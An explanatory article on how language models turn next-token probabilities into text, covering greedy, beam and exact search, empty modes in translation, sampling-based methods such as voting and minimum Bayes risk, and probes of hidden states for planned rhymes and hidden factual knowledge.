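# A language model's distribution over responses and the text decoded from it

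## From next-token probabilities to a single answer

A language model is a statistical model that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Chat assistants, coding tools and translation systems built on large language models repeat this computation many times to produce one reply. The user sees only that reply, although the model assigns a probability to every reply it could produce. A separate procedure, called the decoding rule, uses the probabilities to choose the text, so two decoding rules can produce different replies from the same model to the same prompt.

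Most models in use today are autoregressive, meaning they produce text from left to right and each new piece depends on everything before it. Some newer models work on a whole block of text at once, but *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) describes autoregressive models as the dominant kind, and the account below concerns those.

### One step of generation

The pieces of text are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks and a few special symbols. The usual way to build a vocabulary of tokens is byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new unit. Baptista and colleagues illustrate it with the string "abcababc". The most frequent pair, "ab", becomes a new symbol "d", which gives "dcddc". Next "dc" becomes "e", which gives "ede". The string has shrunk from eight symbols to three, while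 the vocabulary has grown from three to five. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the typical size of a real vocabulary between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens. Some current models exceed that. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives 196,608 for a model with 250 billion parameters.

In a generation step, the software first splits the prompt into tokens and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that the model learned in training. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector, called a hidden state, for every position in the text, and most layers mix in information from other positions. Solar Open 2, for example, has 48 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 4,096 numbers. Only the last layer's hidden state at the last position feeds the output directly. *From Tokens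 To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes this vector as the input to the "language modeling head".

That final part of the model gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, the logit. In the form that Aboulalaâ sets out, each token v has a vector u of its own, and its logit is the inner product of u with the final hidden state h: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. Logits can be any real numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

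$$p(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token v, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. Exponentiating makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the scores add up to 1, which gives the next-token distribution. Suppose only two tokens matter, "No" with a logit of 0.405 and "Yes" with a logit of 0. The exponentials are 1.5 and 1, so "No" gets 1.5/2.5 = 0.6 and "Yes" gets 0.4. Adding the same constant to both logits would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between the logits. The softmax never returns exactly zero, so even a token that is absurd in context keeps a small probability.

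At each step, the model outputs a probability distribution over next tokens, from which one token must still be chosen. *Heads or Tails* (2025) treats this choice as a separate sampling function, which takes the distribution and a random number between 0 and 1 and returns one token. Aboulalaâ compares it to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, divided into segments as long as the tokens' probabilities. If "No" occupies the segment from 0 to 0.6 and "Yes" the rest, a random number of 0.37 yields "No" and one of 0.83 yields "Yes". All the randomness enters here, so the same model with the same prompt and the same random numbers gives the same text. Greedy decoding uses no random number and takes the most probable token at every step. Other rules change the distribution before the draw, by applying a temperature setting or removing improbable tokens.

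The chosen token is added to the end of the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text. Generation stops when the chosen token is the end-of-sequence token, a vocabulary item that marks the end of a response, or when the text reaches a length limit. *From Tokens To Agents* explains that developers append the end-of-sequence token to every training example, so the model learns to predict it where a text would naturally end.

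### The probability of a whole response

Each step yields probabilities for one token, but what a user cares about is the complete response. The chain rule of probability connects the two. For a prompt x and a response y made of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the last of which is the end-of-sequence token,

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\; p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

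The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities the model gave to each of its tokens, given the tokens before it. The probabilities of all complete responses together form the sequence distribution. The product must include the probability of the end-of-sequence token. Without it, the finished response "No" could not be distinguished from the beginning of "No never", and the probabilities of all strings would not sum to 1. *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* (2023) includes this token as a separate factor in its formula.

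A very small example shows how the two levels can disagree. Take a model whose response to some prompt always has two words, each of them a single token. The first is "No" with probability 0.6 or "Yes" with probability 0.4. After "No" comes "never" (0.55) or "sorry" (0.45). After "Yes" always comes "always". The end-of-sequence token then follows with certainty and contributes a factor of 1. (A real softmax would leave a trace of probability on every other token; the example rounds those traces to zero.)

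| First token | Second token | Complete response | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No (0.6) | never (0.55) | No never | 0.33 |
| No (0.6) | sorry (0.45) | No sorry | 0.27 |
| Yes (0.4) | always (1.0) | Yes always | 0.40 |

Greedy decoding compares 0.6 with 0.4 and picks "No", then compares 0.55 with 0.45 and picks "never". It outputs "No never", which has a probability of 0.33, although "Yes always" has a probability of 0.40. Both comparisons are correct, but the probability of a first token is the combined probability of every response that begins with it. Two responses share the 0.6 for "No", while the 0.4 for "Yes" belongs to a single response. Greedy decoding never revisits its first choice, so it misses the more probable response. Baptista and colleagues point out that, in models generally, a less probable early token can lead to a more probable response.

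### Exact scores for a distribution nobody can list

The table above lists the complete sequence distribution, but no such table exists for a real model. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) notes that sequence models generally do not compute the probability of an entire sequence directly but build it from token probabilities. The model stores a procedure for computing next-token distributions, and this procedure implicitly defines the sequence distribution.

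One can still compute the exact probability of any single complete response by giving the model the prompt and the response, reading off the probability of each token in turn, and multiplying these probabilities. The response can also be one that a person wrote. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) distinguishes this use of a language model, evaluating how likely a text is, from sampling texts and searching for the most likely one. These three tasks differ greatly in difficulty.

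The exact score belongs to a sequence of tokens, and the same string of characters can usually be split into tokens in many ways. For example, "never" might be one token, or "ne" followed by "ver". *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (2023) points out that the true probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of all its splits, which is typically infeasible to compute because the number of splits grows exponentially. In practice, people score only the split that the tokenizer produces by default. In what follows, a "response" means a sequence of tokens, for which the score is exact.

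There are too many possible responses to list. With a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, there are about 10^53 sequences of ten tokens and about 10^529 of a hundred. Greedy decoding needs only one pass over the vocabulary per step, or fewer than two million comparisons for ten tokens. This explains its appeal despite the failure in the table.

No algorithm can efficiently find the most probable response for every model, unless every problem in the class NP can be solved efficiently. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that the task is NP-hard by constructing a model from a logical formula with m true-or-false variables. The model first writes m random bits, which assign a value to each variable. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the text stops there, with probability 2^-m. If not, the model adds one more random bit before it stops, which halves the probability.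 The most probable text therefore contains a satisfying assignment whenever one exists, so finding that text would reveal whether the formula can be satisfied, which is itself an NP-hard problem. Each next-token distribution in this model is easy to compute, so the difficulty lies entirely in the search. The proof concerns the worst case, and the search may be easier for a trained model. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of decoding methods, cites work that carried out an exact search on machine translation models.

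Sampling is the easiest of the three uses. The decoder draws the first token from its next-token distribution, then draws each later token from the distribution that follows the tokens already chosen, until the response ends. This produces each complete response with exactly the probability that the chain rule gives it. In the example, producing "No sorry" requires drawing "No" (0.6) and then "sorry" (0.45), so it appears in 27% of runs, matching its entry in the table. Aboulalaâ stresses how convenient it is that looking only one token ahead is enough to sample exactly from the distribution over whole texts, although it is not enough to find the most probable text. The guarantee holds only if the decoding rule leaves the model's next-token distributions unchanged.

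### What one sample reveals

Since nobody can list the sequence distribution, people know it mainly through samples. If the example model returns "No never", the reader learns little more than that this response has a probability above zero. A reader with access to the model's probabilities can compute that its probability is 0.33, but this doesn't show whether the other 0.67 belongs to one response or is spread over thousands. A response's probability is enough to establish that it is the most likely response only if it is above one half.

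The next-token distributions along the sampled path show that "Yes" had probability 0.4 at the first step, but not what would have followed it. A reader therefore can't tell from them that the whole 0.4 goes to a single response. Finding that out requires running the model again, starting from "Yes". Welleck and colleagues report that commercial interfaces increasingly withhold next-token distributions, partly for security, so many users can't see even the 0.4.

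Every individual response of realistic length has a tiny probability. In an example from Aboulalaâ, the leading token has a probability of 0.45 at every step. The chance of drawing it seven times in a row is 0.45^7, about 0.0037, or one draw in 270. (The paper prints 0.0023, which is the value for 0.42.) A low probability for a whole response is therefore no sign that anything odd has happened. Aboulalaâ describes high probability as meaning "typical, not correct", so a highly probable response can still be false.

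More samples help, but slowly. In 100 draws from the example model, the expected counts are 40 for "Yes always" and 33 for "No never", but the gap between them has a standard error of about 8.5. In roughly one such experiment in five, "No never" would appear more often than "Yes always". Sampling is even less reliable for rare responses. A response with a probability of 0.01 fails to appear in 100 draws more than a third of the time.

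### Reward models and best-of-N

Since a typical response may not be correct, a user may also draw several samples to pick the best by another standard, such as a reward model's score. A reward model, often itself built from a language model, takes a prompt and a complete response and returns a number meant to reflect the response's quality or correctness. Developers may train it to approximate human preferences between responses, or to predict the probability that a solution to a mathematical problem is right, in which case the literature often calls it a verifier. The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N. As Welleck and colleagues define it, a generation procedure produces N responses to the same prompt, a scoring function rates each of them, and the user receives the one with the highest score.

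Suppose a reward model rates "Yes always" above the other two responses. A single sample returns it 40% of the time. With four independent samples, best-of-N returns it whenever at least one sample is "Yes always", which happens with probability 1 − 0.6^4, or about 87%. Four runs of greedy decoding would give the reward model four copies of "No never".

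## The most probable text and the most probable answer

Without a reward model, a user who wants a single reply has to rely on the language model's own probabilities, and the choice can depend on whether the user looks for the most probable text or the most probable answer. In the three-response example, the most probable text, or mode, is "Yes always" at 0.40. But if the prompt is a yes-or-no question, "No never" and "No sorry" are two wordings of the same answer, with a combined probability of 0.60, so the most probable answer is no.

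A typical sample can differ from the mode even more sharply. If a model writes 100 tokens, each of them "a" with probability 0.6 or "b" with probability 0.4, the mode is a row of 100 a's. Almost every sample contains roughly 60 a's and 40 b's, and the chance of drawing the mode is 0.6^100, about 6 × 10^-23. The mode is 11 million times more probable than any particular sequence with 60 a's, but there are about 10^28 such sequences. Aboulalaâ calls this the "likelihood trap", meaning that the mode of a distribution over long texts is systematically atypical. Experiments on translation showed that an atypical text can be very bad, though it need not be.

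### Beam search

Greedy decoding misses the mode in the example because it drops "Yes" after one step. Beam search lowers that risk by keeping several partial responses at once, up to a limit called the beam width. At each step it extends every partial response in the beam by every token in the vocabulary, computes the probability of each extended response, and discards all but the most probable few. It carries finished responses along unchanged.

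With a beam width of 2, the first step keeps both "No" (0.6) and "Yes" (0.4). The second step compares "No never" (0.33), "No sorry" (0.27) and "Yes always" (0.40), and keeps "Yes always" and "No never". The search then returns "Yes always", the true mode. A beam width of 1 is greedy decoding. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that widths of 2 to 5 are usually enough in practice.

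Beam search can still fail. If three other first tokens had been more probable than "Yes", a beam of 2 would have dropped "Yes" regardless of what followed it. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes beam search as concentrating on a thin region of high-probability continuations.

### The empty translation

Beam search was the standard decoder for neural machine translation, and researchers had noticed that very wide beams often made translations worse. To find out why, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a search that is guaranteed to find the mode. Each added token lowers a translation's probability, so the search discards any partial translation that is already less probable than the most probable complete one found so far. This pruning made exact search feasible for a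 model translating 2,169 English sentences into German. BLEU, the quality measure in the table, scores a translation's overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100.

| Search | BLEU | Mode missed | Empty output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, containing only the end-of-sequence token. This was true of almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. With a larger and better model, the most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of sentences. Good translations don't necessarily rank just below the empty one either. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) examines a case in which the empty output ranks first and the best translation tenth.

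An empty response can be more probable than a good translation. Suppose the model gives the end-of-sequence token a probability of 0.001 at the first step, and gives each token of a good 20-token translation a probability of 0.6. The empty response has a probability of 0.001, and the translation has a probability of 0.6^20, or about 0.00004, which makes the empty response about 27 times as probable. Shorter responses have fewer factors below 1 to multiply. The empty response also has only one possible wording, whereas longer responses tend to have more acceptable wordings, with the probability split among them.

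A narrow beam avoids the empty output because the end-of-sequence token is an improbable first token and drops out immediately. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, turned this into a general account of why the errors of beam search help. They work with surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability, and prove that greedy decoding maximises the following quantity when λ is very large:

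$$\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda \sum_t \left(u_t - u_t^{\min}\right)^2$$

Here $u_t$ is the surprisal of the chosen token and $u_t^{\min}$ is that of the most probable token at the same step. Beam search maximises a version of this objective defined over sets of responses. The penalty rules out responses, such as the empty response, that achieve a high total probability through one very improbable step. Meister and colleagues connect the penalty to the psycholinguistic hypothesis that speakers prefer to spread information evenly over an utterance.

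Their English-French experiment fits the account. The BLEU score of ordinary beam search fell from 36.42 at width 5 to 14.66 at width 500, while the best penalty kept it at 36.35. However, the penalties that encode evenness most directly, such as the variance of surprisal, helped least. Most of the improvement may come from avoiding very improbable tokens, and rather little from evenness itself.

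### How rare the mode can be

Stahlberg and Byrne took the empty modes as a sign of a serious fault in the model. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, put more of the blame on the decision to look for the mode. They trained models to translate German, Nepali and Sinhala to and from English, and drew 1,000 unmodified samples for each input. On sentences held out from the training data, the beam-search output appeared among the samples for 54.3 to 92.2% of inputs, depending on the language pair. For Nepali and Sinhala, where training data were scarce, they also tested on text from a different domain, and the figure fell to between 4.8 and 8.4%.

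The empty string was rare too. In the test domains, it appeared at least once in 1,000 samples for 2.8 to 33.3% of inputs, and for those inputs it appeared about 1.2 times on average. It could still be the mode, because the other outputs also had very low probabilities. For 87.3% of the Sinhala-English test inputs, all 1,000 samples were different.

The samples matched human translations in length and word statistics better than beam search did, so the distribution as a whole had captured much about human translations that its mode did not reflect. But single samples scored below beam search on average, by a wide margin for German.

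### Noise in the training data

Even a model that had learned its training distribution perfectly could have a bad mode. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, show this with a sentence that has 20 equally likely good translations. A fraction ε of the training examples instead contains one of 10 bad outputs, also equally likely. Each good translation has a probability of (1 − ε)/20 and each bad output ε/10, so a bad output becomes the mode once ε exceeds one third. If the 20 translations are replaced with 2^100 possible abstracts for a scientific paper, the threshold drops to about 8 × 10^-30. A bad output would then be the mode even if only one training example in a trillion were bad, although a user who sampled from the model would almost never see one.

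Searching for the mode is vulnerable to noise with little variety, while sampling is vulnerable to highly varied noise, such as spelling errors. If each word in 100-word training stories is misspelled with probability 0.1, samples from a perfect model contain ten errors on average, while the mode contains none. The chance of sampling an error-free story is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. (The paper prints 10^-100, which is the chance of misspelling every word.)

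Yoshida and colleagues then computed exact modes for language models with 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 instructions. The mode was empty for 70.7% of instructions with LLaMA, a 2023 base model. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA trained further on instructions, it was empty for 16% and 7.7%. In *Making the Most of your Model*, a thesis on the same work, Yoshida (2023) attributes one bad mode, a tag meaning "no output", to Alpaca's training data. The tag appears 28 times in the 52,000 training examples and was the mode for 46 of the 1,000 instructions.

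Whether a model's most probable response is empty depends more on how many ways a correct response can be worded than on how long it is. When Alpaca is asked to recite the Declaration of Independence, which has essentially one correct wording, its most probable response is 151 tokens from the preamble. When it is asked for a brief paragraph on the benefits of attending Arizona State University, which could be worded in an enormous number of ways, its most probable response is empty.

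### Modes under a condition

If a few bad outputs are more probable than many good ones, one remedy is to exclude them and look for the most probable response among the rest. Yoshida and colleagues first did this with length, by searching for the most probable translation with exactly L tokens. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the overall mode is empty. The mode at 12 tokens is "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", which is a good translation and only about five times less probable than the empty one. Fixed-length modes were nearly always fluent and relevant once L was large enough for a complete sentence, though the search required too much computation to test lengths above 12 tokens.

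Stahlberg and Byrne had been less encouraged by a similar test. They required only that outputs be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, and many modes were barely longer than that, since a minimum still allows the shortest permitted outputs to be the most probable. When they fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search slightly outperformed beam search, with a BLEU of 37.9 against 37.0 on the sentences they could finish. The two sets of results therefore agree more closely than the conclusions drawn from them, but a real user doesn't know the right length in advance.

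Length alone was also not enough for LLaMA. When Yoshida blocked the empty output, the mode for 17.2% of instructions became a fragment of LaTeX, a typesetting language. The condition has to be something like "a complete and relevant response", and no exact search can handle that. An approximate search can use Bayes' rule. The probability of a response given a property A is proportional to its ordinary probability times the probability that it has the property, so beam search can rank partial responses by

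$$\log p(y_{1:t} \mid x) + \log P(A \mid x, y_{1:t})$$

where a trained classifier estimates the second term, the chance that the finished response will have property A. In the LLaMA experiment of Yoshida and colleagues, human raters preferred the output of this search to that of ordinary beam search in 55.0% of cases and the reverse in 30.5%. The classifier had learned from a reward model's judgements of quality, however, so the gain comes partly from the reward model. The thesis instead uses completeness and relevance as the conditions, and reports clear improvements from 500 labelled examples.

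### Probability and correctness in newer models

According to Aboulalaâ, conversational systems had largely abandoned beam search by 2026. The mode still matters because several newer methods favour probable responses in other ways, and one of them, the power distribution, can collapse to short outputs for the reasons above. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) tested whether more probable responses are more often correct. They used models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3 families with up to 8 billion parameters, eight decoding methods and six benchmarks.

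Across different questions in one benchmark, more probable responses were usually correct more often, most clearly on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. This could be simply because easy questions tend to get more probable answers. But a decoder chooses between responses to the same question, and there the relationship mostly disappeared. Among 32 responses per question, the correlations between probability and correctness were spread evenly around zero, except on MATH500, where the average was positive. The correlations tended to be higher on questions that the model usually got right.

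This result is stronger evidence about current practice than the translation studies, but it doesn't show what the exact modes of these models look like, because the beam search used at most three beams and adjusted scores for length. In the main experiments, the Qwen3 models also answered without the extended reasoning they can produce first.

### Summing over reasoning traces

Extended reasoning widens the gap between the most probable text and the most probable answer. A model of this kind first writes a trace, often of thousands of tokens, and then a final answer. Many traces lead to the same answer. Write r for a trace and a for an answer, and count different wordings of the answer as the same a. The chain rule then gives

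$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the traces that lead to it. Suppose one trace with a probability of 0.05 leads to the answer 12, while 40 traces with a probability of 0.01 each lead to 15. The most probable single text ends in 12, but across these traces 15 has a total probability of 0.40, eight times that of 12.

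Nobody can compute this sum exactly, for the same reason that nobody can list the sequence distribution. The probability of "12" at the end of one trace doesn't help much, because it is $P(a \mid x, r)$ for that trace alone and can be close to 1 even if hardly any other trace leads to 12. Sampling estimates the sum directly, because the expected share of samples that end in an answer equals that answer's total probability.

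### Majority voting

Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, uses this fact. The software draws N responses, extracts the final answer from each, groups equivalent answers and returns the most frequent one. In the yes-or-no example, a vote over five samples returns "no" about 68% of the time, and a vote over 101 samples does so about 98% of the time. With enough samples, the vote settles on the most probable answer. If the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.6, drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to return that answer, which is a particular concern on factual questions.

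Zenn and Geiping compared plain voting, which counts every response equally, with voting weighted by each response's probability. They sampled the responses at a low temperature, which makes probable tokens even more probable. Plain voting did better. They suggest that this is because probability is a poor guide to which response to a given question is correct.

The weights also count a response's probability twice, because a probable response already appears more often among the samples. With samples from the unmodified distribution, the expected weight in the example is 0.40², or 0.16, for "yes" and 0.33² + 0.27², or about 0.18, for "no", so the lead of "no" nearly disappears. If the 0.60 for "no" had been split equally among three wordings, "yes" would have won.

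### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Voting needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two translations or summaries are rarely identical, so a vote among them would usually be a tie. Minimum Bayes risk decoding replaces exact matches with a similarity score, u(y, h), which rates a candidate h against another response y as if y were the reference. The ideal choice is the candidate with the highest expected similarity to the model's own responses. Eikema and Aziz approximate it with S samples, which serve both as candidates and as references:

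$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{h} \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} u\left(y^{(s)}, h\right)$$

The similarity score u determines which response this rule returns. If u is 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise, the ideal choice is the mode, "Yes always". If u is 1 whenever two responses give the same answer, the rule becomes majority voting and returns a "no". A score in between can give partial credit, such as 1 for identical texts and 0.5 for texts that share only a first word. "No never" then has the highest expected score, 0.33 + 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.465, compared with 0.435 for "No sorry" and 0.40 for "Yes always". An empty response resembles almost nothing else in the sample, so it scores badly even when it is the mode.

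Eikema and Aziz compared this rule, using 30 samples per sentence, with beam search. They scored the translations with METEOR, another measure of similarity to a human translation. For German, the rule averaged 34.4, against 37.1 for beam search and 23.6 for a single sample. For Nepali and Sinhala, it scored 26.0, against 24.3 for beam search and 21.8 for a single sample, although beam search scored slightly higher on translation into English. The comparison somewhat favours the rule, because the rule also uses METEOR as its similarity score.

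Both voting and minimum Bayes risk decoding favor responses that agree with others, so they pass over an excellent response that resembles few others. Eikema and Aziz measured how much quality is lost this way by letting an oracle, which could see the human translation, choose from the same 30 samples. Its choices averaged 38.3 for German and 28.9 for Nepali and Sinhala, better than beam search in both cases.

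## What hidden states hold that sampled text does not show

In Eikema and Aziz's translation experiment, the oracle found better translations among the 30 samples because it had a human translation to compare them with. Users have no such reference, so researchers have looked for signs of quality in the hidden states from which the model computes its probabilities.

The model computes the next-token distribution directly from only the final hidden state, but it also uses the other hidden states in later steps of generation. Those states can contain information that matters for a word twenty tokens ahead but has no visible effect on the next token's probabilities. A single pass over the prompt produces its hidden states, whereas estimating the probabilities of later words by sampling requires generating many continuations.

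Some researchers read a model's hidden states before or during generation to predict text it has not yet produced. Others give the model a question and a complete candidate answer, then use the resulting hidden states to predict whether the answer is correct.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from hidden states, while the language model itself stays fixed. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used probes to predict which word would end the next line of a poem. Their probe computes

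$$f(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where h is a hidden state, and training on examples sets the matrix W and the vector b. The output is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the hidden state contains information about the property in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

A successful probe doesn't show that the language model uses the information the probe finds, and some of that information may come from the probe's own training. Suppose a hidden state records only that the first line of a couplet ends in "fright". A probe trained on a thousand couplets can learn that the next line often ends in "night", and will predict the rhyme even if the model has computed nothing about it. *Before the Choice* (2026) lists this kind of reconstruction as one of three possible explanations for a probe's success. The other two are that the hidden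 state encodes general relations in the situation and that the model has worked out the later options. More than one of these can be true at once.

Interventions test whether the model uses the information in its hidden states. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts, copy a hidden state from one run into the same place in the other, and let the model continue. For example, the prompts might be poems with different rhymes. If the patched run produces a line that follows the other poem's rhyme, the information in the copied state influences the output. A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because the model may keep the information elsewhere or in several places.

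### Predicting text that does not exist yet

*Future Lens* (2023) describes several ways to predict later tokens from a single hidden state. One trains a linear map from the hidden state to the model's predictions several tokens ahead. Another inserts the state into the model as it processes an unrelated text and measures how well the model then predicts the tokens it predicted in the original text.

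The choice between "a" and "an" is a good test of whether hidden states hold information about later words, because the right article depends on the sound of a word the model has not yet written. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) uses a linear method to forecast that word from the hidden state at the point where the model chooses the article. The top-5 agreement between this forecast and the model's own prediction of the word peaked at around 90% in late layers, far above the level for randomly chosen tokens.

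Ma and Rui trained probes on continuations of 1,000 passages of general text. The probes' accuracy at predicting later tokens from hidden states fell steadily with distance, and eight tokens ahead they did no better than a guess based on how common each token is.

Broader properties of a response can be predicted much further in advance. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) summarises two studies from 2025. Dong and colleagues used hidden states from the prompt to predict the length of the response, the number of reasoning steps and the choice of characters in a story. Zhang and colleagues predicted whether an answer would be correct before the model had fully formulated it.

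Early signals of an answer's content seem to be weaker. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that hidden states early in a reasoning trace sometimes carry a coarse signal of the final answer, especially on tasks that depend more on understanding meaning than on several steps of reasoning. Answers based on this signal were less accurate than answers the model gave without writing any reasoning, so the model probably had not worked out a solution before it wrote out its reasoning.

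A hidden state may also contain information about alternatives that the model does not write. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) tests this on synthetic path-finding problems with more than one correct route. It measures mutual information, which is how much one quantity reveals about another. On short problems, the hidden states of a model trained to predict the next token carried 7.6 times as much information about a correct route that the model didn't choose as about an unrelated decoy. On long problems, where accuracy fell from 92% to 60%, the ratio was 1.45.

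These results still fall well short of giving the probability of every final answer. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) studies that distribution without using hidden states, by tracking how GPT-3.5's chances of producing different responses change with each new token. It finds evidence of "forking tokens", single tokens whose choice changes the outcome, even when the final answer seems certain.

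### Planned rhymes

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a case in which information about a later word also shaped the text leading up to it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude 3.5 Haiku ended the second line of the couplet with "rabbit". *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes how the researchers traced this word with a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into 30 million features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline before the second line.

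The researchers then suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green". This changed the predicted final word only when they did it at the newline. In a separate test on 25 poems, the model ended its line with the word whose feature they had added in 70% of cases. A reader of the couplet sees "rabbit" and cannot tell that "habit" was also a candidate. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems.

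Ma and Rui looked for the same mechanism in open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. The rhyming word came eight tokens after the newline on average. Their probes had failed at that distance on ordinary text, but in couplets, probes at the newline predicted the rhyming word far better. In the largest model of each family, probes at the newline also did clearly better than probes one position later, so the information was concentrated at the newline.

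But patching the newline redirected the rhyme in only one of these models, Gemma-3-27B. At the best layer, 63% of the sampled lines took the new rhyme. The 95% interval is wide, from 48 to 78%, because the test used only five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the newline had almost no effect, while patching the last word of the first line worked at every layer. The probes had detected information at the newline that these two models apparently didn't use for the rhyme. Ma and Rui report that *What's the plan?* (2026), which adds a steering vector at a single token, also locates the information at the last word in most open models up to 30 billion parameters.

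A model writing a rhyming couplet could rely on the last word of the first line and still choose its rhyme only at the end of the second. If so, changing the intended rhyme should not affect the earlier words in the second line. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that steering rhyme features changed those words more than ordinary sampling did in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion.

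Jacopin's experiments on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters found no sign of a plan at the newline. Steering there made the added word the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples but did not change the rhyme. Replacing the whole hidden state at the newline, at every layer, changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin considers this a limit on how far the Anthropic finding extends, not a refutation, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is far larger and the method of finding features was different. On the evidence so far, only some models plan at the newline, and small models may not plan rhymes at all.

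### Hidden knowledge

Hidden states can also help identify correct answers that the model almost never writes. Orgad and colleagues gave early evidence of this in 2024 by using a probe to choose the best of 30 generated answers to a question. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues asked whether models contain more factual knowledge than their output probabilities express.

They define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Take a question q, a set of correct answers and a set of plausible incorrect ones. Let Ω be the set of all pairs of a correct answer a and an incorrect answer ã, and let S be a score computed from the model. The degree of knowledge is the share of pairs that the score ranks correctly:

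$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

Two correct and four incorrect answers form eight pairs, so a score that ranks six of them correctly gives K = 0.75. A value of 1 counts as full knowledge. Every comparison is between answers to the same question, so separating easy questions from hard ones does not raise K. The full definition also averages over different wordings of the question, but the experiment used one wording.

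An external score may use only output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tested three:

- the probability of the answer given the question
- the same probability adjusted for length
- the probability that the model labels the answer correct when a second prompt asks it to judge

An internal score may use hidden states. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher average K than every external score. Nobody can test every possible external score, so the three external scores tested stand in for the rest.

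The experiment tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about who a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, or who wrote a book. For each question, the researchers generated one answer by greedy decoding and sampled 1,000 more at temperature 1. The dataset's correct answer was missing from these for 64% of questions, so the researchers added it. A separate language model graded the answers and was more than 99% accurate when checked against human labels.

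The internal score came from a linear probe applied to a hidden state after the model had processed the question and a candidate answer. The probe was trained on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly by greedy decoding. For each question, it learned to distinguish that correct answer from an incorrect one sampled at a high temperature.

The probe ranked answers better than all three external scores for every model and every type of question. Its K was 40% higher on average than that of the best external score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. The best external score was always the one in which the model judged a proposed answer.

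For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never produced it. The figure falls to 7.2% when counting only questions where no correct answer appeared in any wording and the dataset's answer had a probability below 0.01. The correct answer is rare in these cases but still possible. An answer with a probability of 0.003 would be missing from 1,000 samples about 5% of the time.

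One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table shows how six candidates ranked by Gemma's scores.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability | Judged correct | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
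| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

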